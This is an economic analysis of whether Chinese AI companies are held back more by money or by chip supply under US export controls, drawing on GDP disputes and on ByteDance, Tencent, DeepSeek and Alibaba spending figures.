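# China's economy and its access to advanced AI chips under export controls

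## The chips, the controls and the state of China's economy

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan, home to most of the other important makers of these machines, have added their own restrictions. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent still obtain AI chips, though fewer and often weaker ones than their American rivals. Over the same period, China's economy has slowed under a long property slump. The question is whether China could buy, rent, smuggle or make more AI chips if its economy were stronger, and fewer if it were weaker.

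China's economy affects its access to advanced chips through the amount that companies and the state can spend on chips, and the effect depends on how many more chips extra spending obtains. Buyers face a budget limit when they get fewer chips because they lack money, and a supply limit when they have money to spend but no more chips are on offer to them. Extra money eases a budget limit but does little about a supply limit, unless a higher bid brings to market chips that nobody would otherwise have sold.

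### AI chips and how to count them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. It can do thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The American company Nvidia dominates the market, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. Compute is the total calculating capacity of the AI chips that a company or country can use.

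An accelerator combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. The memory holds the model's parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and feeds them to the logic die. The speed of this memory often limits how fast the chip can run a model. A model writes text in small pieces, or tokens, and the chip has to read through the parameters again for each new token. The memory of an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, delivers 3.35 terabytes a second. If the parameters fill 70 gigabytes, the chip can read them about 48 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 48 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is.

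Factories print the logic die with light. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, labelled with a number of nanometres that no longer matches any particular dimension on the chip. A smaller number means more transistors per area, and so more arithmetic from the same silicon and electricity. TSMC of Taiwan makes the H100 on a 4-nanometre-class node. Chipmakers print the finest patterns with EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for older machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it ship them to China. Chinese factories make chips at small nodes by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

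The usual unit for comparing fleets of different chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which counts a chip by its peak arithmetic speed relative to the H100. At peak, an H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion. One H20 therefore counts as 0.15 H100e, and a million of them as about 150,000 H100e.

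The H100e ignores memory and software. The H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100's, and could read through the 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second. The H20 can therefore answer a single user faster than an H100, although it counts as only 0.15 H100e. That figure is more accurate for training, which depends more on arithmetic. Nvidia's later H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 and counts as exactly 1 H100e, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. Engineers have written most AI code for Nvidia's programming tools, so a Huawei chip usually does less useful work than an Nvidia chip with the same peak speed. Totals in H100e therefore tend to understate what China's H20s can do in running models and to overstate what its home-made chips can do.

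### The controls and the four routes to compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first of these rules in October 2022. They covered chips that crossed two thresholds, one for arithmetic and one for the speed at which chips exchange data with each other. BIS measures arithmetic by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The limit was 4,800, and Nvidia's H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. Because a chip had to cross both thresholds to be covered, Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed, slowed the data exchange, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The rules also cut Chinese factories off from American machines and expertise for making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below.

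BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance per square millimetre, which blocked companies from selling several small chips in place of a large one. It also extended the controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Chips scoring above 4,800 now needed a licence, and lesser restrictions began at 2,400. Nvidia's H20 scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the lower threshold. No threshold yet applied to memory, so the H20 could combine weak processing power with fast memory.

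In December 2024 BIS restricted the sale of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The rule applied to the Korean factories because they use American technology. It hurt Chinese chipmakers more than Chinese chip buyers because HBM already mounted in a finished accelerator fell under the rules for accelerators instead.

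The last step in this series, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. It exempted eighteen close partners of the United States and capped most other countries at roughly 50,000 H100-class chips each over three years. One purpose was to stop chips from reaching Chinese users through third countries. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. No general cap has since applied to data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

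China can still get compute in four ways. The first is licensed imports, currently mostly of the H200, which need approval from both the US and Chinese governments. The second is smuggling chips that BIS has not licensed, through shell companies and resellers in third countries. The third is remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips in a foreign data centre and uses them over a network. A US rule of November 2026 addresses this. The fourth is domestic production, as at Huawei, though older machines and scarce HBM limit what China can make. Offering more money can get a buyer smuggled chips but not a licence.

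### Growth and the dispute over it

The financial side of "the economy" covers five conditions: growth, public finances, company cash flow, capital markets, and foreign trade and the currency. In 2026, some of them moved in opposite directions.

China's official growth has held up in 2026. Output grew 5.0% from a year earlier in the first quarter and 4.3% in the second, or 4.7% for the first half, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Second Quarter* (2026). Growth was 4.5% in the third quarter and 4.6% over the first nine months, as Financial Express' *China's economy grew 4.5% in Q3* (2026) reported; the government's target for the year is 4.5% to 5%. Forecasters expect little change in the short run. The World Bank's *Rebalancing Growth* (2026) projected 4.4% for the year in July. In October, the International Monetary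 Fund (IMF) projected 4.5% for 2026 and 4.0% for 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *IMF Raises Global Growth Outlook Despite Geopolitical Tensions* (2026).

Growth varied widely across sectors. In the first half of the year, construction shrank by 4.0%, while information transmission, software and information technology services, which includes internet and cloud companies, grew by 10.7%. That sector makes up about 6% of the economy and contributed roughly 0.6 of the 4.7 percentage points of growth.

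By October domestic demand was very weak. Officials at the statistics bureau's monthly press conference reported that retail sales were only 0.4% higher than a year earlier, according to a state news site (彭, 2026, *中国发布丨10月国民经济运行总体平稳、向新向优*). From January to October, fixed-asset investment, which is spending on buildings, infrastructure and equipment, was 8.1% lower than in the same months of 2025. Property investment fell 21.6%, infrastructure 5.1% and manufacturing 2.9%. But investment in information services, the category closest to data centres, rose 20.5%. Consumer prices were 0.7% higher than a year earlier. Producer prices, which factories charge, were up 5.7% after falling for years.

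Several independent economists think that the official growth rate is too high. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* (2025) put growth at 2.5% to 3.0% in 2025, against an official 5%, and at around 1% late in that year. Rhodium, an American research firm, has criticised the statistics for a decade. It forecast growth of between 1% and 2.5% for 2026, according to The Standard's *China economy grew below 3 pc in 2025*. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, BOFIT, put 2025 growth only about one percentage point below the official rate, according to Econbrowser's blog post *Official GDP vs. Alternatives*. The official rates up to 2025 in the table are those that the IMF uses.

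| Year | Official growth (%) | Rhodium Group (%) | BOFIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.1 | below zero | – |
| 2023 | 5.4 | 1.5–2.0 | – |
| 2024 | 5.0 | 2.4–2.8 | – |
| 2025 | 5.0 | 2.5–3.0 | about 4 |
| 2026 | 4.6 (January–September) | 1–2.5 (forecast) | – |

The largest disagreement is over investment. Fixed-asset investment fell by 11% from a year earlier between July and November 2025, yet in the official accounts investment still added 0.9 points to third-quarter growth. The two measures treat land sales, second-hand equipment and inventories differently, but Rhodium doubts that this can explain so large a gap and notes that the bureau has not explained it. Rhodium estimates that net exports and household consumption each added 1.7 points to growth in 2025, and government consumption about 0.4. These sum to 3.8 points, so total growth of 2.5 to 3.0% implies that investment subtracted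 roughly one point.

Some of the recorded fall in investment may be a correction of figures that were too high in earlier years. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, leaves open how much, and Rhodium itself writes that this series overstated investment in the past. If local officials removed invented projects from their reports in 2025, actual investment fell by less than the series did, and growth that year was higher than Rhodium's estimate, though the level of output would have been lower all along.

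BOFIT's model differs from the official calculation only in the price adjustment. Statisticians calculate real growth by adjusting growth in money terms for the change in prices, which they measure with an index called the GDP deflator. In the IMF's figures, China's GDP grew by 3.9% in money terms in 2025 while the deflator fell by 1.0%, which gives real growth of about 5%. If prices across the economy had actually stayed flat, real growth would have been 3.9%, about the same as BOFIT's result, which OSW gives as just under 4%.

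The error caused by price changes may have reversed direction in 2026. One of the bureau's published methods divides a sector's value added, its sales minus its purchases of materials and services, by a single price index. Suppose a factory sold goods for 100 and bought inputs for 80 last year, so its value added was 20. If it makes the same goods from the same inputs this year at October's prices, with selling prices up 5.7% and input prices up 7.9%, it sells for 105.7 and buys for 86.3, leaving 19.4. Dividing that by 1.057 gives 18.3, an apparent fall of 8% even though the factory's output hasn't changed. The method understates growth when input prices rise faster than selling prices and overstates it when they fall faster. The bureau also tracks physical volumes directly for some sectors, so the net effect on total GDP is hard to judge, but the 2025 discrepancy can't be assumed to hold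 unchanged in 2026.

Rhodium Group also argued, in *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* (2025), that official growth's steady pace of around 5% after 2022 was implausible. In the thirteen quarters from mid-2023 to September 2026, official growth stayed between 4.3% and 5.4%, through a property collapse and a tariff war. Such steadiness is suspicious, but it doesn't show what the true rate was.

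An opinion column, Daily Maverick's *China's economic slowdown exposes the limits of the AI success story* (2026), goes further and puts real growth closer to zero than to the official target, but it does not say who made the estimate. Rhodium's forecast for 2026 would fit that description, since most of its range lies below 2.25%. However, the forecast dates from December 2025 and assumed that net exports would add 1.0 to 1.5 points to growth. The Straits Times' *China's economy misses forecasts with across-the-board slowdown* (2026) reports that net exports supplied almost 40% of official growth in the third quarter, which is about 1.8 points. There is good evidence that true growth is below the official rate, but much weaker evidence for any particular lower number, and no published calculation cited here supports a figure near zero for 2026. The IMF and World Bank forecasts do not settle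 the matter, since both rely largely on the bureau's data.

The disagreement is mainly about construction and other investment. Neither Rhodium nor BOFIT bases its case on the internet and software companies that buy most of the accelerators, so for chips the subject of the disagreement matters more than its size.

### Public finances, company cash, capital markets and trade

China's public debt looks moderate or very high depending on which borrowers are counted as part of the government. The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), the fund's regular review of the economy, put debt on the government's budget at 68.4% of GDP in 2025. Adding government-guided investment funds and local government financing vehicles, the companies through which cities and provinces borrow off the budget, brings it to 126.6%. The Chinese authorities reject the wider measure. Of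 the vehicles' debt, they count only what local governments explicitly back, which was 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023. IMF staff base their estimate on what the vehicles do and get about four times as much. Few of these companies earn enough to cover their costs, which supports the IMF's measure, at least as a guide to what taxpayers may end up paying.

The property slump has hurt local governments directly. Their financing from land sales fell from 2.4% of GDP in 2020 to 0.7% in 2025, according to the IMF. On the wider measure, the public deficit was 14.3% of GDP in 2025. The IMF still judges the overall risk to the state's credit to be moderate, because ample domestic savings let the government borrow cheaply.

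The yield on China's ten-year government bonds was 1.65% in October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *China GDP Growth Beats Estimates At 4.5% In Jul-Sep Quarter* (2026). Such a low yield shows that China has savings available to invest, though it does not prove that a private AI company can raise money as easily as the government. Willing borrowers are scarce. Bank loans in yuan grew by only 6.3% in the year to November 2025, a record low according to Rhodium, and in November 2026 the central bank was wary of cutting interest rates while demand for loans was already weak.

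彭 reported that large industrial firms earned 6.03 trillion yuan in profit in the first nine months of 2026, 15.5% more than a year before. That gain is at risk because input costs are rising faster than selling prices. The total includes steel mills and carmakers as well as electronics firms but excludes internet companies, so it is a poor guide to how much the main chip buyers can spend.

Foreign trade is the strongest of the five conditions. Exports in January to October 2026 were 17.6% higher than a year earlier, measured in yuan, and exceeded imports by 7.2 trillion yuan, a little over $1 trillion. The IMF estimates that the central bank and other authorities held $3.7 trillion in foreign reserves at the end of 2025. China therefore has no shortage of dollars to buy chips. The yuan, at about 6.68 to the dollar in October, had gained more than 4% since the start of the year, so a chip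 with an unchanged dollar price cost a Chinese buyer about 4% less. But China's export earnings depend partly on the worldwide boom in AI investment, which has raised demand for Chinese electronics. If that boom ended, China would lose export income at the same time as chips became easier to find.

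## Is China short of money or short of chips?

China's trade surplus of more than $1 trillion could pay for far more AI chips than the country buys. But companies place most of the orders, and each one needs enough money of its own and a willing seller.

### How the two limits work

Take one buyer and one route, such as licensed imports. Let B be the buyer's budget for that route, p the price of a chip, and S the number of chips on offer to the buyer at that price. The buyer can pay for B/p chips and can find S of them, so it gets the smaller number:

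chips obtained = min(B/p, S)

The buyer faces a budget limit when B/p is smaller than S, and a supply limit when it is larger. Under a budget limit, each p dollars added to or cut from the budget changes purchases by one chip. Under a supply limit, a budget cut doesn't reduce purchases unless the budget falls below p × S, the cost of all the chips on offer. A supply-limited company can therefore lose a lot of money in a downturn and still buy the same number of chips.

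A fixed S suits an official quota, but on other routes sellers offer more when the price rises. For example, a smuggler takes on a riskier shipment, or a data centre in Malaysia turns away another customer. Suppose that the number of chips on offer rises by e% when the price rises by 1%. Spending is price times quantity, so it rises by about (1 + e)%. Buyers who spend 1% more therefore get about e/(1 + e)% more chips, and the rest of the extra money goes to higher prices. If e is 1, buyers who double their spending get 41% more chips, and buyers who halve it get 29% fewer. If e is 0.25, they get 15% more or 13% fewer. If e is zero, the number of chips never changes, and extra money either raises the price or goes unspent.

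The value of e also depends on the time period. Over a few months, chip factories already running at full capacity can add very little output, however much customers offer. Over several years, money can pay for new factories, if the builders can get the machines for them.

The formula describes all buyers on a route together. One company can get more chips by outbidding its Chinese rivals, but then the rivals get fewer and China as a whole may get no more. So a rich company having more chips than a poor one is weak evidence that a richer China would have more.

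### What ByteDance could afford

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is one of China's largest buyers of AI chips. It planned 160 billion yuan of capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, for 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). About 85 billion yuan ($12 billion) of this was for AI processors. At the $27,000 that Chinese buyers reportedly expected to pay for each H200, that would buy about 450,000 chips.

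ByteDance could not buy nearly that many. US licences allowed each large Chinese buyer up to 100,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, which approves each purchase, at first let only about 10,000 of ByteDance's chips into the mainland, partly to protect Chinese chipmakers. Most of the rest had to stay outside, largely in Hong Kong.

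| What sets the number | H200s | Cost at $27,000 each | Share of the chip budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's chip budget | about 450,000 | $12 billion | 100% |
| US licence | up to 100,000 | $2.7 billion | about 22% |
| First mainland deliveries | about 10,000 | $0.27 billion | about 2% |

ByteDance's budget would have to fall by more than three quarters before it, rather than the licence, limited how many chips the company could buy. It would have to fall by about 98% before it was too small to pay for the first mainland deliveries alone. Even if the price rose more than fourfold, to about $120,000 a chip, ByteDance could still pay for every chip the licence allowed.

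The inputs are uncertain because they come from unnamed sources and the accounts conflict, but the conclusion holds under each of them. Munene's *ByteDance Plans $14 Billion NVIDIA H200 Chip Purchase to Expand AI Capacity* gives a budget of 85 billion yuan for 2025 and a plan for close to 100 billion, or $14.3 billion, in 2026. On those figures ByteDance could afford about 530,000 H200s, and its budget would have to fall by 81% before money became the limit. The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026* puts the price at about $20,000, which means ByteDance could afford 600,000 and its budget would have to fall by 83%.

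ByteDance's whole budget of 85 billion yuan is the better figure to compare with the licence, even though it had to cover every kind of AI processor, because the company could move money from one kind of chip to another. It reportedly expected to buy only 20,000 H200s if the sales went ahead, which would have cost about $400 million at the lower price.

ByteDance might also have spent more than 85 billion yuan if the restrictions on Nvidia's chips had eased, according to the Financial Times report. Companies set their budgets partly by what they expect to be able to buy, so a published budget can be small because chips are scarce and may understate what the company could raise.

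After buying 100,000 H200s, ByteDance would still have about 66 billion yuan of its chip budget. It can spend some of that on Chinese accelerators and some on leasing data centres abroad, which was its backup plan and already costs it billions of dollars. Where those routes are also tight, part of the money goes into higher prices, which raise the profits of chipmakers, landlords and smugglers. ByteDance can keep whatever is left or pay it to shareholders. A strict quota on one route therefore increases demand on the others, and a company is short of chips overall only when it has used up every route it is willing to take.

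### Telling the two limits apart

Few companies publish both how many chips they wanted to buy and how many they could get. Outsiders have to infer from indirect signs whether money or chip supply is the limit, and each sign can mislead because it has another possible explanation.

| Sign | Buyers short of money | Buyers short of chips | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspent budgets | Buyers spend all they have and try to borrow more | Buyers have cash left after buying all they can | The company may not want more chips |
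| Queues | Sellers look for customers | Customers wait and sellers ration | Buyers who expect rationing order more than they need |
| Price premiums | Chips resell at or below the maker's price | Chips resell well above it | Part of the premium may pay for transport and legal risk |
| Idle stock | Sellers hold chips that they may sell but nobody buys | Sellers hold none, or hold chips that they may not sell | Owners may lack the power or software to run chips they have |

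The H200 market has shown two of these signs at once, a long queue and unsold stock. According to press reports at the end of 2025, Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Yet Nvidia reportedly still had 500,000 chips in stock after the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in 2026. A queue and unsold stock can exist together only if something other than price prevents sales, and here it was the need for permits from the US and Chinese governments.

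The two million H200s are not a good measure of what Chinese companies could pay for. At $27,000 each, the chips would have cost $54 billion. ByteDance planned capex of 160 billion yuan for the year. KrASIA's *Tencent tempers AI spending as profits rise for a twelfth straight quarter* reports that Alibaba had announced 380 billion yuan over three years, or about 127 billion a year. Tencent spent roughly 79 billion in 2025. The three figures total about 366 billion yuan, or $52 billion, which had to cover buildings, power and networks as well as chips. If all three had spent the same share on chips as ByteDance planned to, they could have afforded about one million H200s.

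Smaller buyers would add to that figure, and the large ones could have raised their budgets, but many of the orders were probably attempts to get a place in the queue. Nvidia's stock of 700,000 and the 400,000 or so chips that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had approval to buy in January 2026 were each below the million that buyers could afford, so chips were the limit at the time. If both governments had fully opened the market and Nvidia had made more chips, Chinese companies would have reached the limit of their budgets at around a million H200s a year.

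### Tencent's spending cut in 2025

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, is a harder case because it gave two explanations for the same cut in capital spending (capex). Tencent (2025) reported capex of 13.0 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2025, 24% less than a year earlier. The company had told investors to expect capex for the year in the "low teens" as a percentage of revenue, which analysts took to mean about 90 billion yuan, but it fell short of that guidance.

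Lack of money can't explain the cut. In the same quarter, Tencent's free cash flow, its cash from operations minus capex, was 58.5 billion yuan, more than four times what it invested. It had 102.4 billion yuan more cash than debt. It also spent HK$21.1 billion, about 19 billion yuan, buying back its own shares, more than it put into data centres and chips.

*Tencent slows spending due to lack of GPUs* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Tencent's managers attributed the lower spending to "a change in terms of AI chip availability". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells. On the same call, however, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the company had enough GPUs for its internal use. Sun, writing for the business site TMTPost, noted that Lau was answering a question about whether Tencent was investing too cautiously. An executive answering that question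 has a reason to say that the company lacks nothing important.

The two statements are compatible. Mo and Goh report in *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results* that, according to Lau, Tencent serves its own products first when chips are short and rents out what is left. Its own engineers could therefore have all the chips they asked for while its cloud customers went without. Lau added that cloud revenue would have grown faster without the shortage, though the managers described the effect as limited.

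KrASIA, which translates articles from the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, offered another explanation. WeChat protects Tencent's main business, so Tencent has less reason than Alibaba to take on large fixed costs for AI. On this view, Tencent was short of neither money nor chips and did not want many more chips. The model above does not cover a company like this, which would not buy more chips even if it had more money or more chips were available.

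Later events fit the supply explanation better, though they don't prove it. Reuters' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* reports that Tencent's capex reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times the figure a year earlier. Together with prepayments for compute, this spending pushed Tencent's free cash flow to minus 69.1 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc*. If Tencent had all the chips it wanted in 2025, its demand must have risen sharply since then, possibly because of the success of its AI assistant WorkBuddy.

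This spending has not ended the shortage of the best chips. In November 2026 Tencent's managers said that advanced compute had become scarcer abroad after the new US rule and that their next model would take longer to train, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. They did not expect cloud revenue to suffer, because Chinese chips can run the services that bring in most of it. Tencent can therefore be short of chips for training models while having enough to run them.

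### DeepSeek and the start-ups

The best-known statement that China is short of chips rather than money comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that publishes its AI models for anyone to download. When an interviewer asked about fundraising in July 2024, Liang replied, "Money has never been the problem for us", and said the problem was the bans on advanced chips, in the translation given by ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Liang also said that Chinese innovation did not lack capital, pointing to the profits of ByteDance and Tencent, but lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people.

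The remark is good evidence about DeepSeek in 2024 but poor evidence about other start-ups. DeepSeek needed no outside investors because High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, paid for its research, and few young companies have such a backer. In the same interview, Liang said that the six other Chinese start-ups building large models were all burning money and that perhaps two or three would survive.

By 2026 DeepSeek did want outside money. It closed its first funding round in late May, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang, according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. A transcript of Liang's meeting with investors that month leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), and the many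 articles about it all depend on the same leak.

According to the transcript, Liang wanted 200,000 Huawei accelerators to train a leading model and got 16,000, or 8% of his request. Huawei could make roughly 750,000 chips that year for all Chinese AI companies combined, and Liang expected the shortage to last about three years. The larger internet companies got more chips than DeepSeek did. Liang said this was because they needed Huawei's chips more, as DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. If so, need mattered as well as money in deciding who got Huawei's chips, and a larger budget might not have gotten DeepSeek a larger allocation.

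By a rough calculation, DeepSeek's $7.4 billion in new funds would have paid for about 145,000 Huawei chips. This assumes that each chip cost as much as an H200 and that DeepSeek, like ByteDance, spent 88 cents on buildings, power and networks for every dollar spent on chips, which brings the total to about $51,000 per chip. The 16,000 chips that DeepSeek got would have taken about 11% of the funds, so supply was clearly the limit. DeepSeek would have run out of money before it reached 200,000 chips, but at half the total cost per chip, it could have bought all 200,000.

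Other passages in the transcript point to money more directly. Liang said that the largest AI models had about 800 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, while the most advanced Chinese models had tens of billions. DeepSeek could not train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute. Liang contradicted himself about preparing high-quality training data, at least in the translation published in The Low Down's *full transcript of deepseek founder liang wenfengs fundraising meeting*. In one answer, he attributed the difficulty to DeepSeek's low level of capital. In a later answer, he said that the bottleneck was time and that more money would make little difference.

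If the transcript is genuine, Liang was speaking to investors while raising money, so he had an interest in saying that DeepSeek needed more capital. Admitting that Huawei would supply only 8% of the chips DeepSeek wanted does not help to raise funds, so that figure deserves more trust than his complaint about capital. DeepSeek's budget limit is also partly its own choice. Liang described a policy of "restraint", with low prices and free models, which leaves DeepSeek with less revenue to spend on chips.

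Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks Chinese laboratories lack both money and chips. He told a US House committee in April that export controls and "limited capital resources" together restrict their compute, and that start-ups suffer most (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

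These comparisons show that Chinese companies spend much less, but not why. Alibaba drew up its plan when it could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, so it had little reason to budget for them. Lifting the controls would probably close some of the spending gap, but not all of it, because Microsoft's capex in 2025 was more than three times what ByteDance planned for 2026.

Shortages of money and chips can both limit China at once, as in Chan's combination, because buyers differ, even though in the simple model only one limit can hold back a given buyer on a given route. In late 2025 and early 2026, ByteDance and Tencent had money that they could not turn into the chips they wanted, so a moderate rise or fall in their income would have had little effect on how many chips they got. Start-ups without a patron like High-Flyer depend on investors, whose willingness to pay varies with the economy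 and the stock market. Extra money would buy these start-ups more compute wherever they can find a seller.

The chip shortage at the large platforms makes things harder for start-ups, many of which rent chips from cloud companies. When a platform serves its own products first, as Tencent did in 2025, it has fewer chips to rent out. Even a start-up with plenty of cash may then find none to rent, and one with little cash also has to compete on price for the chips that are available.

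## How economic conditions change the money available for chips

Companies, investors and the state all pay for China's AI chips, and a slowdown affects each of them differently. Companies pay the most. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts Chinese capital spending on AI infrastructure at 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure, and at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports a similar 2026 estimate from the rating agency Moody's for the leading technology companies, $140 billion, up from $65 billion in 2025. The two estimates only weakly confirm each other, since both depend on the companies' own spending plans.

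Spending doubled in a year of slow growth and very weak retail sales, so chip budgets don't simply follow GDP. Rhodium Group attributes much of the increase to supply. A chip shortage limited capex growth to 33% in 2025, and in 2026 Chinese factories made more chips and H200s became easier to get. These supply changes make it harder to tell from company budgets how the economy affects chip spending.

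Part of the increase also pays for higher prices. Tencent's Martin Lau said in November that equipment prices had been high all year and would stay high in 2027 before falling substantially in 2028, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*.

### Company cash flow

Until 2025, the big internet platforms could pay for their data centres with profits from shopping, games and advertising. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025, but minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, Tencent and Alibaba alone had a combined free cash flow of minus 104 billion.

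| Company | Capex in 2025 (billion yuan) | Capex in 2026 (billion yuan) | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 79 | 166 (January–September) | −69 |
| Alibaba | 123 | 118 (April–September) | −34.5 |
| Baidu | – | 11.4 (April–June) | – |
| ByteDance | – | about 200 (budget for the year) | – |

Tencent's third-quarter cash flow looks worse than its business. The company paid 65.1 billion yuan of its 81.4 billion in capex in cash during the quarter. Free cash flow was minus 69 billion, so cash flow before those payments was roughly minus 4 billion, compared with more than 58 billion a year earlier. Net profit hardly changed, so the likely cause is prepayments for compute, which came to about 51 billion yuan in the second quarter, according to Rhodium Group. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, told analysts that these prepayments had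 peaked, though they may stay near that level through 2027. Paying in advance is one way for a rich company to get priority when chips are scarce.

Alibaba's capex fell from 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter to 50.5 billion in the third, still 60% more than a year earlier. The company had $72.8 billion in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September, after raising $10.2 billion by selling new shares in August, as wallstreet-online's *Alibaba* reports. This money would last more than three years at the third quarter's rate of outflow, ignoring debts that fall due. Moody's is more cautious and thinks the large Chinese and American companies have enough cash for 12 to 24 months of heavy spending before their credit quality suffers materially.

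Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said on 19 November that the company might lower both its capital spending and its target of 20 gigawatts of computing capacity, and that he expected free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, according to HK01's *阿里ADR早段升3.6% 季度資本性支出飆六成 管理層擬降支出目標*. This is the clearest sign so far that money could limit one of the big platforms. But Wu spoke only days after the new US rule on remote access, which left Alibaba with fewer advanced chips to spend money on, so the possible cuts could reflect a shortage of money, of chips, or of both.

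ByteDance raised its budget for AI infrastructure from 160 billion to about 200 billion yuan during the year, and some projections go as high as $70 billion, according to Exame's *Na China sem ChatGPT e Claude* (2026). The $70 billion projection exceeds the company's 2025 net profit, which was $42 billion according to people familiar with its accounts cited in Huang's *TikTok parent’s revenue grows as AI spending pressures profits*. ByteDance's net profit margin fell from 26% in 2023 to about 16.7% in the first half of 2026. In September, a group of banks agreed to lend it $29.6 billion, or close to 200 billion yuan. More than 30% of its revenue comes from abroad, so a Chinese slowdown would hurt ByteDance less than a company that earns everything at home.

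A weaker consumer economy would cut these budgets by less than the cash flow figures suggest. In 2025 the large cloud companies got 57% of their revenue from Chinese consumption, through shopping, entertainment and advertising, according to a Chinese summary of Rhodium's study, 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent had combined revenue of 479 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.9 trillion at a yearly rate. If 57% of that depends on Chinese consumers, a 5% fall in the consumer part would reduce their combined revenue by about 55 billion yuan a year. Their capex in the same quarter was 528 billion yuan at a yearly rate. Even if their costs didn't fall and they cut capex by the full 55 billion, it would drop by only about 10%. ByteDance's bank loan is more than three times as large as the lost revenue.

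So far the domestic slowdown shows up unevenly in Alibaba's and Tencent's accounts. Alibaba reported that customer management revenue, the advertising fees and commissions that merchants pay, was 5% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier, or 1% higher after adjusting for a new incentive programme. Tencent's revenue growth slowed to 8%, but the weakness came from abroad. Its domestic games revenue grew by 11% while its international games revenue shrank by 9%, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Profit at Alibaba's e-commerce group fell by 44% in the year to March 2026, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan. Weak demand may have made that price war fiercer, but Alibaba's losses from it have since narrowed even though retail sales have not recovered.

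### Why AI itself earns so little

The platforms need their old businesses because AI brings in little money of its own. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an October 2026 report by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho cited in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* sets out the underlying estimates, which are annualised (recent revenue scaled up to a full year).

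| Company | Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4.0 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 |
| Zhipu AI | 1.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 |
| Six Chinese companies | 11.0 |
| Anthropic | 65 |
| OpenAI | 40 |

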